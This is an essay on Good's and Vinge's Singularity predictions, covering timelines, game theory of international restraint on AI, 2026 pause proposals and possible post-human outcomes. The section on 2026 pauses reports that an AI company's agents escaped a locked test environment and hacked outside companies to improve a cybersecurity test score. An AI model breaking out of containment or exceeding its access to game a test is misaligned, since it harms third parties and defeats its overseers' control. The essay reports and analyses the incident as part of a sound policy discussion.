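Good had also written about close partnerships between people and computers. He expected them to produce the best intellectual work until somebody built an ultraintelligent machine, because computers were faster and more accurate at routine calculation and people had more imagination. Newman, his old chief at Bletchley Park, had suggested to him in 1946 that a mathematician might use a computer as "rough paper". Good thought that by about 1980 the achievements of such partnerships would persuade donors to fund an ultraintelligent machine. Vinge treated the partnerships themselves as a route to superhuman intelligence.

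Vinge thought *intelligence amplification* (IA), using computers to enhance human intelligence, was very likely a much easier road than AI. In humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved", so engineers could build on a working mind without first having to find out what a mind is. He thought IA had already begun, and wrote in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test in existence.

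Vinge proposed a programme of research, most of it modest. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of people and computers, artists to work more closely with graphics programs, and decision-support systems to take as much guidance from the user as they gave. The internet was advancing fastest of the items on his list, and he thought it might bring about the Singularity first. He also considered direct links to the brain. A link carrying even 100 bits per second would help stroke victims who would otherwise have to pick words from menus. A connection through the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but surgeons would have to place a huge web of electrodes with great precision.

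He had hoped that IA would prove clearly safer than AI, but admitted that it had not. He wrote of his proposals that "about all I am sure of is that they should be considered". One of his informal reviewers had pointed out that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite". The amplified people would also keep their evolved competitive instincts. In 2010 he added that sudden, extreme amplification would not be especially safe, because humans are "naturally bloody-minded", though gradual amplification might be different.

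Vinge's admission was justified, and amplification has another problem. He paraphrased the science-fiction writer David Brin's picture of the partnership, in which the computer supplies processing power and the human supplies desires and goals. This division is stable only while the human has something to contribute, and Vinge noted that the machine side has much more room to grow. In chess, the former world champion Garry Kasparov promoted matches between computer-assisted players, much as Vinge had wanted, but programs later became so strong that a human partner adds very little. If the same happens in other kinds of work, amplification becomes a slower way to reach Good's machine, and people again need to know whether it will do what they want.

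### What each man predicted

| | Good | Vinge |
|---|---|---|
| What has to exist | A machine far better than anyone at every intellectual activity | Greater-than-human intelligence, by any route |
| When | By the end of 2000 | Within thirty years of 1993, and not before 2005 or after 2030 |
| Confidence | "More probable than not" | He would "be surprised" by a date outside the range |
| December 2026 | Missed | Thirty years have passed, but the range has four years left |

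Good's forecast failed, but forecasts made with 60% confidence should fail four times in ten. He was more clearly wrong about hardware. He wrote that large computers would "surely" reach a billion pulses per second by 1980, but ordinary processors didn't reach that speed until about 2000. In 1970 Good still expected an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades, and divided computers into thirteen generations, five of which had yet to arrive.

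Vinge's forecast is harder to judge because he gave two time frames. He believed that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years, a period that ended in March 2023. He then gave a range of 2005 to 2030 so that nobody could accuse him of always placing the event thirty years away, as another writer had accused AI enthusiasts of doing. In 2003 he still considered the range reasonable, and in 2010 he told friends who asked that the Singularity was on schedule.

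Vinge is also less definite about what would count as success. If a PhD with a workstation is already better than any unaided person at an intelligence test, on a generous reading the third route had succeeded before he wrote the essay, but he obviously meant something more. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) set a much stricter standard, requiring creatures who surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". This is nearly Good's definition, except that the creatures need not be machines. Vinge also expected a runaway after which the world would no longer make sense to ordinary people.

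The science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling used that second test against Vinge in a 2004 talk, which the Long Now Foundation (2004) summarised. It was almost 2005, Sterling said, and "the world is still intelligible". He also compared the Singularity to a dot-com idea with no business model, though companies have since found plenty of customers for AI. His timing was unfair, since 2005 was the earliest date Vinge expected. But whether the world remains intelligible is a fair test of Vinge's prediction, which runs to 2030.

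### Signs that it will not happen

Vinge also described what people would see if he was wrong. In 1993 the main sign he gave was that hardware would level off in the early 2000s for lack of automated design. In his fuller 2007 account, the trouble begins with software. Large projects to exploit the new hardware fail so badly that their owners have to abandon them. Customers stop wanting faster chips that nobody can use properly, so manufacturers slow down, even though physics would allow further improvement. Research on materials then stagnates for lack of better computers. Simple, regular components such as data storage are the last to stop improving, which leaves people with superb entertainment, and with huge databases they cannot exploit. Vinge called this period the "Age of Failed Dreams" and imagined elderly nerds in 2040 asking where the Singularity was.

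Little of this has happened. Processors did stop getting much faster in the mid-2000s, about when Vinge suggested, but the cause was heat rather than a failure to automate design. Manufacturers began putting more processors side by side, which pushed computing towards the parallel machines that Good had expected. Neural networks then gave customers a reason to buy as much parallel hardware as they could afford. Vinge had also listed software remaining the province of software engineering as a sign of failure, but the most capable programs now get most of their abilities from training.

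The signs Vinge gave in 1993 that the singularity was approaching fit events somewhat better. He expected automation to replace higher and higher-level jobs and radical ideas to become commonplace ever faster. These are weak evidence, though, because both could happen even if machines never surpass people.

### Where the forecasts stand in December 2026

Some prominent people think machines have already reached human level. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, said artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, pointed out that neither man had given a definition or a test.

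The society's evidence includes ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that requires a system to explore unfamiliar environments without instructions, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. This is strong evidence that the model can learn new tasks by itself, but it does not show that Astra far surpasses the cleverest people at everything, as Good's definition requires, or in every creative dimension, as Vinge's later definition requires.

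Demis Hassabis, who founded the laboratory that became Google DeepMind, puts AGI a little further off. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that in October 2026 he expected it within two to three years, after saying three to five earlier in the year. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. To test for it, he proposes training a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Very few physicists could have done that, so a system that passed would already be well above the ordinary human level in one field.

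Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis, sets a lower bar. His "Minimal AGI" can do the kinds of mental task that people typically can. For years he has put the chance of AGI by 2028 at about 50%.

Heads of AI companies have predicted recent progress fairly well, even though they have an interest in sounding optimistic. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with progress over the previous eighteen months. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months took between six and eighteen.

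If Hassabis's forecast slips by the same proportion, AGI could arrive anytime from 2028 to 2035. This is only a rough guide, because Todd's rule comes from much shorter forecasts. The early dates would leave machines a year or two to go from human-level to superhuman before Vinge's range ends in late 2030, while the late dates fall outside it.

We can also turn Vinge's range into odds. Suppose that by "surprised" he meant a 5% chance of a date before 2005 and 5% of one after 2030, with the other 90% spread evenly over the 26 years between. Leaving aside the possibility that the Singularity never happens, someone who held that view in 1993 and hasn't seen it happen by the end of 2026 should now give it about a 73% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. On this reading, his forecast is bolder than either DeepMind founder's, because AGI in their sense only has to match people, not surpass them.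 Vinge thought there was "little doubt" that more intelligent machines would follow shortly after human-level ones, but whether they could do so by 2030 depends on how much AI speeds up the research that produces them.

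## Why Vinge thought it could not be stopped

Vinge could give a range of dates because he assumed that somebody would go on building. Good, who treated the machine as something people must choose to pay for, did not assume this. Vinge thought people had hardly any choice. In 1993 he wrote, "But if the technological Singularity can happen, it will."

Vinge's reason was competition. He thought every advance in automation brings an advantage, "economic, military, even artistic", so compelling that forbidding such advances by law or custom "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He mentioned fictional laws against building a machine like a human mind, but he did not expect such laws to work in reality. In 1998, Good also appealed to international competition.

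### Competition and deadly fear

Vinge argued that competition drives people to build the technology. He also made a much stronger claim, that progress towards the Singularity would continue even if every government understood the danger and was "in deadly fear of it".

The claim about competition has held up well. Good had worried about finding donors, but in 2026 investors were already willing to fund AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the AI buildout as the most expensive infrastructure bet in history, with roughly 40% of the stock market tied to it.

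Competition can also bring about the Singularity without anyone wanting or deciding to create a superhuman mind. Most advances in automation are small. A bank automates its customer service because a rival has done so, and a software company lets a model write its code for the same reason. Enough of these steps could add up to superhuman intelligence.

Vinge's reason gives much weaker support to his claim about frightened governments. A country that bans something on its own may see someone else get it first, but if every country bans it, only a government that cheats or a company or private group working in secret could do so. Vinge did not explain why the others would fail to notice. He could have pointed to falling prices. If the cost of computing halves every two years, a project that costs $1 billion today will cost about $1 million in twenty years. Inspectors who start with a few large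 laboratories would eventually have to watch thousands of universities and small firms. This is a good reason to expect that someone will eventually evade a ban, but a ban might still work for a decade or two.

### A game between two states

Suppose two states each decide whether to build a superhuman machine or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both build, each gets 2, because both have spent the money and neither has gained a lead. If only one builds, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. In the last column of the table, both states also lose 2 if at least one state builds, because a disaster caused by the machine would harm both.

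| This state | The other state | Payoff to this state | With a shared loss of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 3 | 3 |
| Builds | Holds back | 4 | 2 |
| Holds back | Builds | 0 | −2 |
| Builds | Builds | 2 | 0 |

Without the shared loss, each state does better by building, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other doesn't build, and 2 instead of 0 if the other does. Both therefore build and get 2, though both would have preferred the 3 they would get if neither built. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it fits Vinge's claim about competition.

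With the shared loss, a state that expects the other to hold back now does better by holding back, which gets it 3, than by building, which gets it 2. If it expects the other to build, it still does better by building, because it gets 0 instead of −2. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare.

The decision now depends on trust. If a state thinks the other will hold back with probability *t*, holding back is worth 3t − 2(1 − t) on average and building is worth 2t. Holding back is better if *t* is more than two-thirds. For a shared loss of *L*, restraint becomes the best answer to restraint once *L* exceeds 1, and the trust required is

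t > 2/(1 + L)

A state facing a loss of 2 from a shared disaster needs 67% confidence in the other state to agree, but a state facing a loss of 9 needs only 20%. Fear of a shared disaster therefore makes agreement easier, which counts against Vinge's view that even deadly fear would make no difference.

If a second project adds no further danger, he is right that a state sure the other is building has no reason to hold back, however large *L* is, because the disaster will come anyway. But suppose that each project lowers both states' payoffs by 3, so that two projects lower them by 6. If the other builds, a state then gets −3 by holding back and −4 by building, so it should still hold back. Two projects may well be more dangerous than one, especially if each laboratory skips precautions to stay ahead of the other.

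Small steps make the danger harder to act on. Suppose a hundred advances lie ahead, one of them will bring a shared loss of 20, and nobody knows which. The expected loss from the first advance is only 0.2. If each step otherwise has the payoffs of the original game, both states will take it, and then the next. The expected loss from a single step reaches 1 only when twenty steps are left, and by then there is an 80% chance that the disaster has already happened.

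Governments need less trust if they can check on each other. In the original game, with no shared loss, suppose that inspectors catch a cheat with probability *d*, early enough for the other state to start building too. Cheating brings 4 if it succeeds and 2 if inspectors catch it, or 4 − 2*d* on average, which is less than the 3 for keeping the agreement once *d* is above one-half. So inspections that catch more than half of all cheats in time can hold an agreement together even between governments that fear no shared loss. Catching them in time is hard, though. If the runaway takes less than 100 hours, as in the hard takeoff that Vinge (2005) considered plausible, inspectors have to find the project before it succeeds.

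Agreement is also harder with more parties. If any one of eight other builders could cause the disaster, and each independently has a 95% chance of holding back, the chance that all eight hold back is about 66%, just short of the two-thirds required when the shared loss is 2.

Vinge's claim about governments therefore also depends on the assumption that frightened states can neither trust nor verify each other. He did not defend this assumption in 1993. In 2005 he mentioned "very good arguments" that banning research is "an exercise in futility", but did not give them. He also wrote that nobody can ban secret military research on intelligence amplification. He imagined a hard takeoff as the climax of a military arms race, so he recognised that competition could make the Singularity more dangerous as well as more likely.

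### Weapons that states gave up

Two events early in 1993 counted against that premise. On 13 January governments began signing the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans a whole class of weapons and provides for inspections. On 24 March, six days before Vinge's symposium opened, President F. W. de Klerk told the South African parliament that his country had secretly built six nuclear bombs and then dismantled them.

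Efforts to control nuclear weapons have had mixed results over the longer term. In 1946 the American government proposed international control of atomic energy, but the Soviet government distrusted the terms and tested its own bomb three years later. Both governments kept building weapons even though they feared nuclear war. Yet the weapons spread much less than people expected. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have them in the 1970s, and more than sixty years later only nine do. This is partly because of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, its inspections of nuclear material, and the pressure that the two superpowers put on their allies.

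The treaties on biological and chemical weapons give some idea of how much inspection matters. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, which had helped to draft it, ran a huge secret programme for about two decades. The Chemical Weapons Convention does have inspectors, and by July 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that its members had declared. Inspection did not end cheating altogether, since Syria hid some of its weapons and used them after joining.

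Governments have also restrained research outside the military. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. Existing rules had not prevented the first attempt, much as Vinge would have predicted, but no wave of edited children followed.

These cases show that people do not always build whatever gives them an advantage, but AI differs from them in ways that favour Vinge's view. Most of the weapons that states gave up were not worth much to them. Germs are hard to aim, and a country with nuclear bombs has little need for poison gas. AI can earn money at every stage of its development, and a model that helps to design a drug may also help to design its own successor. Nuclear treaties can allow power stations and forbid bombs because inspectors can weigh uranium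 and measure how far a plant has enriched it. Nobody has an equally good way to measure how close a model is to starting an intelligence explosion. Governments negotiated about the bomb after it had destroyed two cities, whereas an agreement on superhuman machines has to come before the disaster.

In one respect, AI is easier to monitor than most software. Companies train the leading models on huge numbers of advanced chips, which only a few factories can make, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. A government could find these buildings about as easily as a uranium enrichment plant. This advantage will last only as long as the best models need so much hardware.

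### Pauses and proposals in 2026

Two events in 2026 partly tested Vinge's claims. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to improve their score on a cybersecurity test. A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had 1,134 signatories at launch, including chief executives and chief scientists (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*).

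The letter's signers want the tools for a slowdown to be ready if one ever becomes necessary, as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They are not asking anyone to slow down yet. They accept Vinge's claim about competition, writing that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any laboratory from slowing down alone. But they reject his claim about governments, because they think everyone stands to lose enough for an agreement to hold, and they are asking for the means to verify one. Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this work has to start early, because otherwise companies and governments will be unable to coordinate when they need to, or will have to use much worse methods.

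OpenAI did slow down alone for a while. On 18 August 2026, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. New security rules brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* describes a second pause in September. That pause ended on 1 October after eleven days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

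In a pure prisoner's dilemma no company would ever pause alone, so these pauses are evidence against the simplest version of Vinge's argument. But OpenAI had its own reasons to pause, because its agents had broken into other people's systems and it would have taken most of the blame if they had done so again. A company doesn't need an agreement with its rivals to guard against losses it would bear itself. The pauses were also too short for OpenAI to lose its place in the race, and it had released GPT-6 Astra by 11 September. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) listed the ways in which OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing down, and added, "But neither is stopping."

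By November OpenAI had made many of its precautions permanent. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* covers models in research, staff use and public release. The company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. These sensible precautions make building safer but do not limit it. They could even weaken the case for an agreement. If safeguards lowered the shared loss in the game from 2 to 0.5, each state would again do better by building, regardless of what the other did.

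Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the most detailed proposals for slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weak models of the time. He thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. His plan begins with outside evaluators who have the same kind of access as employees, like the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors. Amodei then wants companies in democratic countries to coordinate, with help from governments where the law makes that difficult, and finally democratic governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

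Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, comes close to Vinge's view when he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. But he also wants legislation to slow AI down. His five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and pacing of the most advanced models in general. Under the speed limit, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

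A fixed wait between generations would rule out Yudkowsky's halving series, which depends on that time shrinking towards zero. If "much stronger" means twice as capable, a hundredfold gain takes seven doublings, so the waiting alone would take between 14 and 21 months. A hard takeoff would therefore be impossible in any laboratory that obeys the limit.

Whether every laboratory would obey depends on verification. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, has proposed such limits with perplexity as a shared measure. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, and better models have lower scores. Inspectors could check a single number fairly easily, but a company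 might show them a model weaker than its best. It might also stay within the limit while making its models more capable through reinforcement learning, whose gains perplexity captures poorly.

Verification between rival states is much less advanced. Amodei wants to coordinate with authoritarian governments only as far as possible, because their compliance is hard to check. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, similar to the one Washington and Moscow agreed on in 1963. A hotline helps governments avoid misunderstandings, but neither side can use it to check what the other is building.

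Governments can stop a company within their own territory. On 12 June the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over a security problem. Siddiqui (2026), in *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI*, reports that Anthropic disabled both models for every customer in the world to be sure of complying, but objected that a competitor's model had the same flaw. The government had lifted the restrictions by 30 June, according to Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The order only concerned access to two finished models from one company, so it is weak evidence that governments could prevent every company in the world from building something.

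In September President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the government is considering giving it legal force. A voluntary promise can help in a stag hunt, where each side wants to keep it as long as it expects the others to, but it changes nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side still gains by breaking it.

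Some critics object to letting companies in the race decide how fast it should go. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, rejects Vinge's kind of inevitability, arguing that technology follows money and that regulation can change what makes money. But he doesn't want the industry to regulate itself, and points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is currently winning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence to set a good example, and that this encourages others to race too.

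Other critics fear that the United States would slow down alone and lose its lead to China, where openly available models are catching up. Amodei replies that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions without losing its lead, and that it has other ways of holding China back. Mowshowitz agrees. This argument holds only while the lead lasts, which is a reason to negotiate early.

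In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, company leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. But they also consider it imperative to keep building smarter AI, and write that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems. In September, Altman had discussed a joint pause with rival laboratories, though Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, thought they might struggle to agree.

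Competition was stronger than restraint in 2026. OpenAI's pauses lasted days or weeks, and it decided on them alone, while the companies kept releasing better models. This supports Vinge's claim that competition drives AI development. It is little evidence for or against his claim that frightened governments could not stop that development, because no group of governments has seriously tried.

### Starting an avalanche

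Vinge argued that nobody could prevent the Singularity, but he thought people could still influence how it turned out. "And yet ... we are the initiators," he wrote. He compared the Singularity to an avalanche, since even the largest one starts with something small. People therefore have "the freedom to establish initial conditions" and can bring about outcomes less hostile to themselves, though he admitted that it might not be clear what the right nudge was.

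In this comparison, people can choose how the Singularity happens but not whether it does. The initial conditions could include who builds the first superhuman mind, what aims they give it, how many rivals they have and how quickly the change comes. Amodei similarly writes that the question was never just whether to build AI, but also how.

Vinge favoured a nudge towards intelligence amplification, which would keep people involved. In 2005 he hoped it would bring a soft takeoff, or at least help researchers keep up with events. He wanted governments to encourage public research on it and as many people as possible to benefit from it, because he thought humanity as a whole was already wiser than any single person.

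In the same talk, Vinge used the avalanche to make almost the opposite point. He wrote that the warning signs of a hard takeoff might be like those of an avalanche or an earthquake, and that the event would be "quite possibly beyond any rational planning by ourselves". If small causes have huge effects that nobody can predict even roughly, the freedom to choose the causes is of little use.

Without exact predictions, avalanche crews use explosives to bring down small slides before a dangerous depth of snow builds up. The equivalent for AI is to introduce new abilities gradually and correct failures while they are still small. Good hoped to lengthen the transition in a similar way in 1959. OpenAI's escaped agents did little damage, and their escape led to better safeguards. A long pause may carry its own risk of buildup. If researchers stop but chip factories do not, unused computing power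 accumulates, and the first project to resume could advance very suddenly. An agreement that also limited chips would reduce this risk.

Competition limits the choice of initial conditions too. A laboratory that uses a fifth of its computing power for monitoring has to compete with laboratories that use none, and Vinge expected competition to favour the more dangerous machines. Competition strong enough to make the Singularity inevitable may also overwhelm careful attempts to guide it. If governments can cooperate well enough to set good initial conditions, they may also be able to delay the Singularity.

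## What "the end of the human era" means

Whether governments should go to the trouble of delaying the Singularity depends on what it would do to people. Vinge's phrase for the result, the end of the human era, can mean three different things:

- *displacement*: humans stop being the leading intelligence on Earth
- *unintelligibility*: the future stops making sense to them
- *extinction*: they die out

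Displacement does not imply extinction, since chimpanzees have lived alongside a more intelligent species for a few hundred thousand years without dying out. Nor does displacement imply unintelligibility, since a beginner who plays chess against a strong computer can predict who will win. The future could also become unintelligible without displacement if ordinary technical progress became too fast to follow, which is what Vinge thought von Neumann had in mind.

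Vinge asserted displacement and unintelligibility, but he called extinction only a possibility.

### A "very narrow" vision

In 1995 the magazine *Wired* published a conversation between Vinge and its editor Kevin Kelly. The Elon/Pew Predictions Database, a collection of early forecasts about the internet, preserves part of it. "All sorts of apocalyptic visions are floating around, but mine is very narrow," Vinge told Kelly. He said that if people ever make machines as smart as humans, it is only a small leap to imagine that people will soon make smarter ones, or cause them to be made. He called this "the end of the human era."

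On this account, the human era ends when machines surpass people, whatever the machines do next and even if nobody dies, loses a job or has to take orders from them. Vinge mentioned unintelligibility only to explain the name. He said he called the event a singularity because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

*Wired* went further in its headline, which said machines were about to "rule the human race" as humans have ruled the animals. *Deep Dive The Coming Technological Singularity* (2023) also takes the phrase to be about power, as a time when humans no longer shape the world with the control they have now. But a machine could be more intelligent than every human without ruling them.

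This difference came up when the economist Robin Hanson (1998) invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* contains the thirteen responses he received and Vinge's reply. In one response, the physicist Michael Nielsen doubted that superintelligent machines would necessarily dominate people. He argued that very intelligent beings may not want to run things, and gave the example of the physicist Richard Feynman, who never ran for President. He added that humans and bacteria can both be called the dominant species on Earth because they mostly compete for different things.

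Vinge agreed that people and superhumans might share the same space. Superhumans might prefer to live somewhere else, such as the surface of a neutron star, where they could exchange data faster. People might mistake a superhuman for a force of nature. But he added that second- and third-rate superhumans might be stuck on Earth with everyone else. In the same reply he wrote that the Singularity "does not preclude side-effects such as the destruction of humanity", which again treats extinction as a separate event that might accompany it.

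The table shows how firmly Vinge held each claim at three dates.

| | 1993 | 1995 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Will follow soon after the technology exists | Follows if machines ever match humans | Superhuman intelligence is "a plausible eventuality" |
| Unintelligibility | "Our models must be discarded" | "Completely unknowable" | Progress becomes "qualitatively less understandable" |
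| Extinction | "One possibility" | Not mentioned in the statement | Not ruled out |

### What the rise of humans did to the animals

In both 1993 and 1995, Vinge compared the Singularity to the rise of humans among the animals. The comparison fits displacement well, but it doesn't show what happens to those displaced. People helped wipe out the mammoth and certainly wiped out the dodo. A few hundred thousand chimpanzees survive in shrinking forests. Chickens have multiplied to well over twenty billion, many of them in cages. These fates depend mainly on what people wanted from each species and what they did to its habitat, and have little to do with how intelligent the animals are.

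Vinge wrote that "physical extinction may not be the scariest possibility" and asked readers to think of the different ways people relate to animals. Few people would want to be a chicken, even though chickens have multiplied more during the human era than almost any other bird.

The comparison is weaker on speed. Humans took hundreds of thousands of years to spread across the world, which gave some animals time to adapt to them. Vinge asked what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the Singularity, and admitted that he had only analogies to offer. People would have much less time to adapt than the animals had. But unlike the animals, they can see the change coming and are building the new species themselves.

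### The outcomes Vinge listed

In 1993 Vinge asked how bad the Post-Human era could be if nobody could prevent or confine the Singularity, and answered, "Well ... pretty bad." He gave extinction one sentence, then quoted the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler, who had remarked that governments with such powerful technology might simply decide they no longer needed citizens. In Drexler's version, a few powerful people use the machines to get rid of everyone else.

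Vinge thought a superhuman mind would probably be what the AI researcher Marvin Minsky called a society of mind, made up of many simpler agents working together. Some of these agents might be as intelligent as a person. Some might do nothing but process signals, and would be "more like whales than humans". Others might seem very human but have a one-sided dedication to their task that would put a person in a mental hospital. None of them would have to be flesh and blood, but they might be the closest thing to a human being left.

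Vinge did not explain why this might be scarier than extinction. One reason is that a mind used as a component could suffer for as long as the system runs, and its owner could make a million copies of it, whereas the dead cannot suffer. Whether it would suffer depends on its design. A mind that wants only to filter noise out of a signal may be content. Some people would find that acceptable, but others would find it worse, for the same reason they would object to breeding slaves who enjoyed slavery.

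Vinge described good outcomes too. In one, a person owns a willing slave with a thousand times their abilities, which grants every safe wish and still has 99.9% of its time to itself. It could do work that would fill a person's whole day and night in about a minute and a half. Looking after one person would therefore take little of its time, but looking after a thousand would take all of it. Vinge imagined a universe that people never really understood, full of "benevolent gods," and added that one of his own wishes might be to become one of them.

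That wish leads to the best outcome he thought anyone could ask for, in which humans become their own successors. He hoped that their knowledge of their roots would temper whatever injustice occurred. People who chose to stay as they were would be treated benignly, perhaps even given "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves", though even in this best case they would not really be in charge.

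| Outcome | Who leads | What happens to unaltered people |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Superhuman minds, or a few people who control the technology | They die |
| Minds as components | Superhuman minds | Vinge does not say |
| Benevolent gods | Superhuman minds that grant wishes | They live well in a world they do not understand |
| Humans become their own successors | People who have changed | They receive kind treatment and may believe they are in charge |

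Humans as they are now lose the lead in every row except Drexler's case, in which a government keeps the technology and dispenses with its citizens. Because this displacement happens in nearly all of Vinge's outcomes, good and bad, expecting it gives people little reason to expect one of those outcomes over another.

The table also shows that the word "extinction" is ambiguous. If everyone chose to become something greater, no unaltered humans would be left, just as if everyone had been killed, but nobody would have died. Anyone who wants to prevent extinction has to decide whether the aim is to keep people alive or to keep them human, because Vinge's best outcome might achieve only the first.

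### Immortality and the person who wanted it

Vinge expected a good Singularity to bring immortality, or at least a life as long as the universe could last. But he thought a mind of fixed size could not live forever, because within a few millennia it would resemble "a repeating tape loop" more than a person. To go on living, a mind would have to grow, and he asked what fellow-feeling it could have with its original self once it had become great enough to look back.

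Suppose a woman lives for 50,000 years and her memory can hold fifty years of experience. If her memory never grows and keeps an even sample of her whole life, she retains about eighteen days of her first fifty years, so most of the original person has gone. If it grows enough to keep everything, she still has those fifty years, but they make up only a thousandth of what she remembers, and the original person is a small part of someone else.

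Growth is clearly better than forgetting, since nothing is lost. Vinge agreed that the later being would be everything the original was, and "so much vastly more". The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that two things matter in survival: direct psychological links, such as memories and lasting intentions, and continuity, which consists of overlapping chains of such links. He thought the direct links mattered more. By that standard, the woman keeps more of what matters if her memory grows than if she forgets. But if her character and aims slowly change beyond recognition, she still loses some of what matters, even though the chain never breaks. In his 1998 reply, Vinge wrote that he could imagine living a thousand years, or even ten thousand, but that to live a million or a billion he would have to become something much greater. He added "I don't object!" and meant only that the goal was not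 quite what it had seemed.

If people gradually turn into their successors, whether the human race has survived also depends on how much continuity survival requires. The human era could then end without a clear date.

### Faster minds and different minds

Vinge based his view that the new era would be so strange on a distinction between weak and strong superhumanity. A weakly superhuman mind is a human-like mind that runs faster. At a million times human speed, it would live through about 2,700 years in a day. Vinge thought it would probably burn out after a few weeks of outside time, which it would experience as tens of thousands of years.

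Strong superhumanity means more than faster thinking. Vinge asked his readers to imagine running a dog's mind very fast, and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. The result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first. People differ from dogs in how their minds work, and he supposed that strongly superhuman minds would differ from human minds in a similar way.

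In September 1998, in a message that Hanson forwarded to an email discussion, Vinge applied the distinction to uploading, or copying a human mind into a computer. An upload that only ran faster than the original mind would be weakly superhuman. Its owner might live forever but would never get beyond "the compass of the original blueprint". Outsiders would still see it as a superhuman being. The distinction therefore matters a great deal to what the mind can become, but less to whether people can control it, since a fast enough human-like mind could outmanoeuvre them too.

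Vinge admitted it was hard to say what strong superhumanity would be like, but he named features he considered essential. Strongly superhuman minds would communicate at many different rates, some far faster than speech or writing. They could copy and merge parts of themselves, and a self could grow or shrink to suit the problem it was working on.

Communication alone would be much faster. Linguists estimate that speech carries roughly 40 bits of information per second. Vinge suggested a rate of one million bits per second for a connection through the optic nerve, which would transmit the content of an hour's conversation in about a seventh of a second. Two minds joined this way could easily share memories, and it would be hard to say where one ended and the other began.

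Vinge was most disturbed that the Singularity "contradicts some of our most deeply held notions of being". Losing centre stage mattered less to him. He noticed that his best outcome had begun to look like his worst. Minds that merge and divide offered a place "where we can truly know one another", but they also resembled the worst outcome, in which minds of human size serve as parts of something larger. The two outcomes have the same structure but differ in whether the parts joined willingly and can leave.

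### The "classical frame of good and evil"

Vinge concluded that the new era was "simply too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil". He reasoned that this frame assumes isolated, unchanging minds that communicate only through narrow channels, and that strongly superhuman minds would not be like that.

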